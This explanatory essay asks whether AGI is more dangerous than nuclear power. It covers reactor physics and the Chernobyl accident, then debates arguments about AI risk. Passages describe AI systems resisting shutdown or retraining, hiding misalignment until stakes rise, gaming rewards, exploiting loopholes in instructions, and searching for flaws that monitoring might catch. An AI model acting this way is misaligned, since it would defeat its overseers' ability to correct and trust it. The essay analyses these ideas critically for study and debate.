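# Why would AGI be more dangerous than nuclear power and other technologies?

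## The question, and how nuclear power causes harm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Some researchers believe that such a system could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Sceptics often reply that AGI is one more powerful technology, and that people have learned to live with powerful technologies before. Nuclear power, for example, frightened the public and had serious accidents, but engineers studied those accidents and made it much safer.

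The objection is that earlier dangerous technologies went through a period of fear and accidents and became safer because people found out what had gone wrong and changed the designs and the rules. On this view, since AGI is also a technology, people should expect some accidents, then repairs, then a hazard that societies can manage. The argument is inductive, and its strength depends on whether AGI shares the features that made learning possible in the earlier cases.

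AISafety.info, also called Stampy, is an interactive question-and-answer site about existential risk from AI. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started it. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reported 280 answers online. The site's answer to the objection is that an AGI, unlike a passive reactor, could pursue goals and plan against the people who run it.

That answer depends on the difference between agents and passive technologies. An agent chooses actions over many steps to achieve a goal. A passive technology, such as a dam or a nuclear reactor, has no goals and makes no plans, so it causes harm only through physical failure or human choice.

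Technologies can hurt people by accident, when a part breaks or an operator makes a mistake, or because someone deliberately misuses them. A third kind of harm would come from a system that pursued a goal of its own that nobody meant to give it. Nuclear power can cause the first two kinds: a core can melt, and a government can divert reactor material to bombs. AISafety.info focuses on the third. Its page *What is this site about?* covers AI that acts in ways its designers and users did not intend, and leaves out AI that follows harmful instructions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* describes the new problem as one where "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself". Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, argues that something aiming for the wrong state of the world is much more dangerous than something that only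 does incidental damage. The two sides dispute whether future AI systems will have such aims.

### Chain reactions and Chicago Pile-1

A reactor gets its heat from fission. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons. Some of these leak out of the core, other materials absorb some, and the rest may split more nuclei. Engineers describe this balance with the multiplication factor, *k*. *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), a US Department of Energy training handbook, defines *k* as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1, holds steady if *k* is exactly 1 (the reactor is then "critical"), and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. After *n* generations,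 N₀ neutrons become N₀ × *k*ⁿ.

How fast that growth is in seconds depends on the length of a generation. Most neutrons appear at the instant of fission, and in a worked example in DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) their generation lasts 0.00005 seconds. But about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come later, from the radioactive decay of fission fragments, after 12.5 seconds on average. These delayed neutrons are few, yet they dominate the average:

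0.0065 × 12.5 s + 0.9935 × 0.00005 s ≈ 0.0813 s

This is some 1,600 times longer than the generation time without them, and it gives people and machines time to react.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground in 1942, stacking graphite blocks and lumps of uranium in layers. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, reported that the team irradiated a metal foil near the centre every night during construction and measured its activity the next morning. They plotted the results to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical, about the 56th, and stopped at the 57th. With every neutron absorber removed, *k* was about 1.0006.

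At that value, the power doubles in about 1,155 generations (1.0006ⁿ = 2). The average generation lasts 0.0813 seconds, so doubling takes about 94 seconds. The handbook's figures are only illustrative for a graphite pile, but the result agrees well with Fermi's observation that the intensity doubled in a minute or two. Without delayed neutrons, the same calculation gives a doubling time of about 0.06 seconds.

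The pile was correspondingly simple to control. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, and any one of the pile's cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. An operator could hold the power level by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then. Magnets held two further safety rods outside the pile. If the neutron intensity passed a set limit, the magnets released the rods and weights pulled them in. On the first run, on 2 December 1942, the magnets released the rods at a power of about half a watt.

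The margin for this kind of control is narrow. Once *k* is roughly 0.65 percent above 1, a condition called prompt critical, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and its growth no longer depends on the delayed ones. By the handbook's figures, a reactor a tenth of a percent beyond that point would double its power in about 35 milliseconds, too fast for any operator to respond. What happens next depends on how heating the core affects *k*. In many designs, it lowers *k* and cuts the surge short.

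Fermi had no containment building and no inspectors. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), argues that Chicago stayed safe because he knew the physics in advance and stayed within the limits it set. It adds that he could have been wrong, and that the experiment could not have destroyed humanity in any case.

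The record supports most of this, but the calculated multiplication factors were slightly too low. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official US account of the bomb project, reports that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi knew from his theory what to measure, and the nightly measurements revealed the error before it mattered.

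### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

The worst nuclear power accident in history began with a safety test at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, on the night of 25 to 26 April 1986. Operators were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it spun down, until the emergency diesel generators took over.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and boiling water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs neutrons, so *k* can rise when more of it turns to steam, which is called the positive void effect. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, explains that in a core in steady use, losing all the water would add four to five times the delayed neutron fraction to *k*, enough to take the reactor far past prompt critical. The reactor's design documents had listed the effect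 as negative.

The test started late, soon after a change of shift. Power fell almost to nothing during the preparations, and the operators brought it back only to about 200 megawatts of heat, although the plan called for at least 700. Xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. To compensate, the operators withdrew most of the control rods, which left them little in reserve. They had also disabled automatic shutdown systems, as the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes in its summary of the accident.

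The operators' instruments showed this poorly. At low power they depended on detectors outside the core, which could not show how the reaction was distributed inside it. The computer that calculated the reserve of control rods was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

When the test began, the pumps slowed and the flow of water fell. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, on the foreman's instructions. The control rods had graphite sections below their absorbing parts, and as the rods moved down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the shutdown increased the reaction in the lower core for the first few seconds, and the rods needed 18 seconds to insert fully. In the timeline given by Nuclear Engineering International, alarms for a rapid rise in power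 went off three seconds after the operator pressed the button. The operating log for 1:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped partway. Explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no containment building that could withstand the pressure.

Engineers still disagree about what set off the surge. Some think the slowing pumps let the water boil, and the void effect then produced the surge. Others think the shutdown rods were the main cause.

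The explanation of the causes changed too. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules, and the IAEA's advisers found this plausible. By 1992 the advisers had two more Soviet reports and much more analysis, and the IAEA gave far more weight to the reactor's design and to poor communication between designers, operators and regulators. Soviet engineers had seen the rods add to the reaction in 1983, while starting up an RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania, but nobody corrected the fault at Chernobyl.

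Seven years before Chernobyl, a relief valve stuck open on a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. But a strong containment building kept nearly all of the radioactive material inside, and most later studies found no detectable effect on the health of people living nearby. Both accidents involved confused operators and misleading instruments. Much of the difference in their consequences came from physical barriers and reactor design that did not depend on anyone understanding the situation.

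### How many people it killed

The early toll at Chernobyl is well established. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* counts 31 deaths in the first weeks: one in the explosion, one from a coronary thrombosis, one from burns, and 28 later in treatment centres.

Later deaths are harder to count. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and the governments of the affected countries, projected up to several thousand eventual cancer deaths among the most exposed people, and news reports such as EHS Today's *New Report Pegs Eventual Chernobyl Toll at 4,000 Deaths* gave the figure as 4,000. About 100,000 people in the same population would die of cancer from other causes, so a survey could easily miss an increase of that size. The Forum warned that small changes in the assumed risk of radiation produce large changes in the total. In 2006, Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, two independent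 British scientists, included low doses worldwide and estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths. These totals are projections. The UN's scientific committee on radiation found in 2011, as the UN Information Service reported, that an increase in thyroid cancer was the only evidence of harm from radiation in the general public. About 4,000 people, mostly children at the time of the accident, had developed the disease by 2005, and between nine and 15 of them had died.

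Nuclear power is far safer than coal even on the high estimates of deaths from Chernobyl. Our World in Data, a statistics publisher based in Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, counting both Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The world's reactors have generated on the order of 100,000 terawatt-hours, so if Chernobyl alone eventually kills 60,000 people, that would be 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, about one fortieth of the figure for coal. The sceptics are therefore right that people feared nuclear power more than its record justified, though this conclusion covers electricity generation, not nuclear weapons.

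### How the industry learned

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults, and governments started new research programmes on safety. The IAEA judged that Chernobyl showed the Soviet Union had not applied the accident's lessons about operator training, control-room design and the study of operating experience.

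The Chernobyl accident forced engineers to alter the fuel and add fixed absorbers in the remaining RBMK reactors, which reduced the void effect. They also redesigned the control rods and made them insert faster. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days after the accident, and in September 1986 the IAEA's member states adopted a convention that obliges a country to promptly notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders. In 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to share experience and review one another's plants. Even so, a tsunami higher than the Fukushima plant's defences later led to three meltdowns there.

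This way of learning depends on conditions that are easy to overlook because nuclear power has always met them. One is that the accidents were survivable. Chernobyl ruined a region, but the investigators and their institutions survived, and there were more than a dozen other RBMK reactors left to repair.

The investigators could also work out what had happened, because they knew the physics. Nuclear engineering still had surprises. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, for example, had about three times its expected yield because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert. But investigators could trace such a surprise to a specific reaction and include that reaction in the next calculation.

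The hazard also doesn't adapt to the safeguards. Neutrons behave the same way before and after an engineer redesigns a control rod, so a repair that works in one RBMK reactor works in the others and keeps working. Security against theft and sabotage is harder because guards and inspectors have to plan for opponents who study the defenses and look for ways around them, but those opponents are people rather than the reactor itself.

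## The case that AGI is a different kind of danger

People who think AGI is a special danger expect the AI system itself to act against people. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) calls the damage from a reactor meltdown passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the clean-up. An agent with the wrong objectives would try to defeat the people who wanted to stop it, and it might plan better than they do.

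Carlsmith argued from six premises that AI could permanently disempower humanity, and estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent. In 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. Four claims matter most for the comparison with nuclear power: an AGI will act on goals, training will not reliably give it the intended goals, most goals make it useful to resist correction, and a capable enough agent can resist successfully.

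### The argument from agency

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that plan using a model of the world and understand what they could do with power over people. In a later essay, he adds that the system must also follow through on its plans and care about results far enough in the future for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains little by breaking into extra computers, but one that manages a company's growth over five years has more time to benefit from them. He thinks existing agents meet many of these conditions and that companies will build agents that meet the rest, because a good AI employee would need the same abilities. But he sees no strong commercial reason to build agents that care about results indefinitely far into the future.

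Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, points out that engineers design how an AI system learns and do not directly design its behaviour. The system can therefore become misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developer or user did not intend. One cause is a badly chosen reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Misalignment can also occur when the reward is right but the agent learns a goal that matches it only in training. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

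David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that these examples come from very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours for research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knew what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task when nobody asks it such questions. Thorstad's better point is that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The toy experiments show that training is imprecise, but not that it will produce goals for which an agent would sacrifice humanity.

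Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same intermediate aims. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces it to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. A robot that is supposed to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death. Money, computers and information also help with most goals. Correction is a special problem because retraining an agent to want something else makes its present goal less likely to be achieved. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the retraining, or to hide the need for it.

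Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize this mathematically in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down. Each room contains several states the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state it can't leave. They proved that under most ways of shuffling the agent's rewards among the states, the agent does better by keeping its options open. In a simplified version with 100 possible final outcomes, including shutdown, random rewards would make shutdown the best outcome only one time in 100.

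Thorstad objects that this result depends on how one counts. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would enter it. If that prediction seems silly, because an intelligent agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states was a poor guide to whether agents would avoid shutdown. Training also doesn't shuffle values at random. A decent person could commit any number of crimes against an old woman crossing the street, but the length of the list doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

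Tarsney is more sympathetic. He defines power, roughly, as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, with whatever probabilities it chooses. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals tends to prefer more power, but also that in many choices the options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome is certain to do so under A and has an 11/12 chance under B. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it under A and a 1/4 chance under B. Nobody can say which option a random agent would prefer without knowing its goals.

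The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent with almost any goal would have reason to seek that much power, unless it is already content or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

Carlsmith's later essay reaches a similar conclusion by comparing an agent's best rogue option with its best obedient one. A simple way to write the comparison is that the agent goes rogue if

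*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *A* is the value of the power gained, *I* is the agent's dislike of what it must do to get that power, *F* is the cost of failure, and *S* is the value of continuing to obey. Suppose, for illustration, that *A* = 10, *I* = 2, *F* = 20 and *S* = 5. At a 50 percent chance of success, the left side is −6, which is less than *S*, so the agent obeys. At 95 percent it is 6.6, which is more than *S*, so the agent goes rogue even though its values haven't changed. A very capable agent may also have many routes to power, including some that it does not mind taking, which lowers *I*.

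The claim about resisting correction is the weakest of the four if it means that agents will seek power on a catastrophic scale. Power may be useful to an agent without being worth what the agent would have to do to get it. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, calls the argument about incentives "much less clear" than the arguments about agency and motivation, and says that his own earlier work left it too vague. The claim becomes more plausible as agents become more capable, so the case for a special danger is much stronger for superintelligence than for an AGI about as capable as a person.

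### How an adversary defeats ordinary safety engineering

Engineers usually make a plant safe by making each fault rare and ensuring that no one gets hurt unless several happen at once. This works well when faults occur by chance, but an adversary would search for the kind of dangerous combination that the operators at Chernobyl reached by accident.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a safety system could contain any of 1,000 independent faults, and that each is present with probability 1 in 1,000. A random event that tests one of them finds a fault 0.1 percent of the time. An opponent able to check all of them finds at least one with probability

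1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. If engineers make every fault ten times rarer, the random event finds one 0.01 percent of the time, but the opponent still succeeds about 9.5 percent of the time. To hold the opponent to 0.1 percent, they would have to cut the probability of each fault to about one in a million.

The calculation assumes that the opponent can search undisturbed. If every unsuccessful check instead carries a 1 percent risk that someone notices and stops the search, the opponent's chance of success with the original faults falls from 63 percent to about 9 percent. Monitoring can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the underlying system, if the opponent can't disable the monitor first.

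Bengio describes how a similar search could happen without any hostility. Developers give an AI a goal along with safety instructions in ordinary language, which can only approximate what they want. When the goal is hard to reach within those instructions, the AI has to look for a way to satisfy both, and it may find an interpretation that follows the instructions literally but defeats their purpose. Corporate lawyers do this with laws, and legislators then close the loopholes. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to close the loopholes a superintelligence finds.

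### Ten contrasts with nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be much harder to manage than nuclear technology. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, another online supplement to their book, they list ten contrasts with nuclear weapons.

| What the contrast rests on | How nuclear weapons differ from superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Agency | They are not smarter than humanity. They make no plans of their own, so a country that builds one owns it. |
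| Copying and self-improvement | They do not replicate themselves. They do not improve themselves. They are hard to make, and one weapon in a laboratory cannot become 100,000 a week later. |
| Scientific understanding | Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a weapon will be before they build it. |
| Institutions and incentives | No venture-backed companies are multiplying the stockpile by ten every year. Experts agree that the weapons kill people. Major powers treat nuclear war as a real possibility and work to avoid it. |
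| Severity | Most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors to rebuild. |

The contrasts about agency are only as strong as the argument that AGI would have it. The contrast about copying doesn't depend on that argument, because software is easy to copy whatever its goals are. The contrast in understanding is also solid. Even the designers of Castle Bravo had a theory that was wrong about one reaction but right about the rest, and AI developers have no comparable theory. The three institutional contrasts describe how people have behaved, which could change, so they are more a reason to worry about the next few years than evidence that AGI is dangerous by nature.

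Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI has one advantage over nuclear engineering. Nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, but people who fully understood how to build an AI could choose a great deal about how it thinks. They add that nobody is close to that understanding. They expect little help from AI in solving the problem, because the AI would already have to be very capable and trustworthy, and people have no good way to check its solutions.

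They also claim that humanity has only one chance to get superintelligence right. Nuclear engineers survived their accidents and could learn from them, but after a superintelligence takes control, there may be nobody left who can. This claim covers only systems able to take control. Developers may get many chances to study failures in weaker systems, and the claim is alarming to the extent that those lessons don't apply to stronger ones.

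### Danger without rogue agents

Some people who fear AGI think that the emphasis on rogue agents is a mistake. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the danger comes from the power superintelligence would give to anyone, whether or not it escaped control. Deep knowledge of nature is useful for both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and modern materials, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen draws on Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which holds that some cheap and easily made technology may exist that could end humanity. A superintelligence could find such a technology much sooner than people would, and enable people who now lack the skill to make it.

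On this view, a well-behaved AI from one developer does not solve the problem, because others can build or modify systems without the same restraints. Nielsen even thinks much alignment work makes things worse. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to be a popular product, and its success drew money and talent into the race for more powerful systems.

Nielsen's account doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's objections don't affect it. In his account, the harm comes from human choice, as it does with nuclear technology, but AGI could enable many more people to cause it. Nielsen mentions that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed a very simple nuclear weapon was possible. Nobody is known to have built one, perhaps because the fissile material is so hard to get. An AI could give almost anyone the expertise they lack, but it could not so easily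 get them uranium. The danger Nielsen describes therefore depends on whether some catastrophic technology lacks a similar physical bottleneck, which nobody knows.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) explains why nuclear controls would be hard to copy for AI. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors have definite activities to look for. No similar technical line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a poison. The nuclear line is less clean than the article suggests, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, but it still gives inspectors something to measure.

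Reactors and centrifuges are also hard to move across a border unseen, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once its developer releases it openly. Further training can then cheaply remove the model's safeguards. Private companies do most AI development. In 2023 they produced 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments produced two. Klyman and Piliero compare the specialised chips that advanced AI needs to the fissile material that a bomb needs. The United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power. Governments could therefore restrict who trains the largest models, but they would have much less control over a model after its release.

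A third account holds that the danger lies in plans themselves, and that talk of "agents" obscures this. If a plan were drawn at random from all those that would achieve some enormously difficult technological feat, it would most likely work partly by gathering resources and removing anything that might interfere. People are both an obstacle and a source of materials, so the plan would be deadly even if the system that wrote it had no desires and a person chose to carry it out. This extends the worry to machines that only give advice. But the argument assumes that an AI's plans would resemble random draws from all the plans that work, and Thorstad's point about shuffled values applies here too. Developers train systems on human writing and human judgements, which make some plans far more likely than others. It is uncertain how far that protection would hold for feats beyond anything people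 have done.

### Building only tools

If the danger comes from agents, developers could decline to build them. Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes this in detail in *Keep the Future Human*. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to prevent systems that have all three. His proposal would still allow systems like AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players but is narrow, and auction-bidding bots, which are autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent. Aguirre thinks that tools like these could give people nearly everything they want from AI, though some cures would come later. Carlsmith also expects that systems without long-term goals or coherent plans could do much useful intellectual work.

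The usual reply is that agents are more useful, so companies will build them. A tool that drafts a plan still needs an employee to carry it out, while an agent can do both. Nielsen expects personal assistants, trading systems and military robots to work better with more autonomy, and notes that the market pays for autonomy without paying equally for safety. He also doubts that people will refuse to hand over important decisions. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if its leaders were killed.

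This reply is about incentives, which laws can change. Aguirre wants legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for harm from systems that combine his three properties. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems would face lighter rules. In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he also argues for limits on access and for international cooperation.

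The technical boundary may be harder to maintain than the legal one. Aguirre concedes that progress in any of the three properties tends to bring progress in the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests weakening a system's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do. Neither measure would stop a person from using a passive tool to cause harm, so he also wants strict limits on the public release of powerful models, similar to the limits on sharing details of nuclear technology.

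## The case that AI is a technology like others

Controls as strict as Aguirre's are justified only if advanced AI is unusually dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that advanced AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025.

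In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that a "normal" technology can still do harm. They expect AI to change societies in ways that are hard to predict, as cars and social media did. Their main claim is that AI helps or harms people when someone puts it to use, not when a company develops it. People therefore have many chances to step in, even if the technology itself improves very quickly.

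### Nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for judging whether competition will push countries into using AI carelessly. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no such race in nuclear power. Accidents at power plants hurt people nearby, and the public backlash held the industry back in many countries. A government that tolerated unsafe AI would likewise harm mainly its own people, so it has no obvious reason to join a race.

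Companies are more likely to neglect safety when the harm falls on someone else, as it often does. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies all neglected it until regulation made them bear the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation and competition have rewarded safety in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that social media turned out worse, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm and regulators were slow to act.

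The nuclear comparison doesn't cover every risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to accidents with "otherwise benign" AI, and they need separate arguments against the possibility that a system would pursue goals of its own. The comparison also works best when accidents are local and easy to trace. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden, but the worst damage was close to the plant, and investigators easily identified the reactor responsible. An AI agent could damage computers in many countries at once, and the victims might not know whose agent it was.

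Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI, which they consider a real concern but too secret and too different to analyse in the same essay. The blogger Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that military competition is central to any arms race and that armed forces depend on civilian AI companies. In the summer of 2025, for example, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A government that needs those companies for its defence may hesitate to restrain them. This is a serious gap in the analogy, because governments had less reason to treat selling nuclear electricity as a military contest.

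### The pace of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform economies over decades. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Hospitals that tried a more complex tool for detecting sepsis found that it missed two thirds of cases.

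Alexander and his colleagues reply that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that these examples come from the most careful institutions. While hospitals were struggling with sepsis software, doctors started using ChatGPT on their own. In one survey, 76 percent of doctors said they used it for clinical decisions. In July 2025, after the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, the chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler". X took Grok down briefly, and people went on asking it factual questions once it was back.

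The two sides are partly measuring different things. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion can ignore the answer, so widespread use doesn't mean that AI is making the decisions. But doctors' use of ChatGPT does show that people can come to rely on AI before any institution approves it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards depend heavily on institutions.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 Substack essay, rejects the comparison with electricity because earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. The essay adds that an argument from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change greater than those before it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't go that far. They assume that AI will follow familiar patterns unless there is specific evidence that it won't. This is a reasonable starting point,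 but it doesn't settle whether an ability to plan is such evidence.

### Withholding power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important quantity is a machine's power, rather than its intelligence, which is where warnings about superintelligence usually begin. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. A machine could be extremely capable and still have little power if people didn't give it any.

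On this view, a catastrophe needs a capable system to gain a great deal of power and then use it against people. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from such a system, so they try to make sure it would use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably grow indefinitely but want to keep power in human hands. They would borrow methods from computer security and safety engineering: giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it passes a set limit. Reactors already work this way. Automatic equipment handles whatever is too fast for people, as the magnets did at Chicago Pile-1, while people control the plant as a whole. Narayanan was still defending the distinction between capability and power in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t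 Power*.

Alexander and his colleagues agree that such controls are valuable while AI is about as capable as people, but they don't think control is enough without alignment once AI is much more capable. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all attackers into Mossad (Israel's intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password will probably stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. Even intelligence agencies, which have excellent computer security, need to know whether their own employees are spies.

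Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI won't have such an advantage, because people will have AI too. They see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this true almost by definition, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. Teams of people and computers beat computers alone at chess for some years, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this example but attribute it to the computer's speed, which they think matters in few other tasks.

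The case that AI is a technology like others is strongest where power depends on physical access or legal authority, which an AI can't gain through intelligence alone. It is weaker where people benefit from handing power to AI. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies will keep control because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. That would discourage a company from using a system that fails every week, but not one that works well for years before a single serious failure.

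### Small tasks before large ones

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system that much responsibility, because a system has to behave sensibly on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and the manufacturer would redesign it.

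This is a good argument when the faults are ordinary ones. If a robot had an independent 0.3 percent chance of a serious failure on each errand, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 errands without a serious failure (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Completing that many without one is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent.

The calculation assumes that the robot would behave the same way when more was at stake, but an agent that wanted power might not. In the earlier invented example of Carlsmith's comparison, an agent with a 95 percent chance of success went rogue for power worth 10. If it could gain power worth only 1 from a small errand, the left side of the inequality would fall to about −2 and it would obey. It would obey on every errand of that size, so we could learn nothing from its record about what it would do with a larger opportunity.

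Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem deceptive alignment, in which a system appears aligned until it has enough power to do harm. They consider it an important engineering problem that developers can work on throughout a system's life. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to look for deception, and keep further defences outside the model in case the deception goes undetected. These are real advantages that investigators would like to have when they suspect a person of lying. But some engineering problems are harder than others, and calling deception an engineering problem doesn't show that developers will solve it in time.

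Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that companies test as patiently as the argument requires. Grok's developers had instructed it to avoid political correctness, and it went much too far in front of millions of people. The failure was obvious and X could reverse it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will notice when a system behaves badly. It fits less well with their claim that people will notice before the system is used for anything important.

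### Asteroids and nuclear wars

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further observation could settle the question. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and better measurements resolved the question. An estimated 10 percent chance of nuclear war within ten years is different, because most of the uncertainty is about future events. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment is more like the asteroid, since research could show whether the assumptions behind the paperclip story are true of real systems.

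The distinction matters for deciding when to act. Suppose that a disaster would cost 100 units, has a 2 percent chance of happening, and can be prevented for 1 unit. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 2, so prevention is worthwhile. But if a measurement costing 0.1 would show in time whether the disaster was coming, it would be much cheaper to measure first and pay for prevention only if necessary:

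0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.12

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal. The proposal works only if the answer comes while prevention is still possible. Astronomers had seven years to study the asteroid YR4, but nobody knows how long researchers have to study misalignment.

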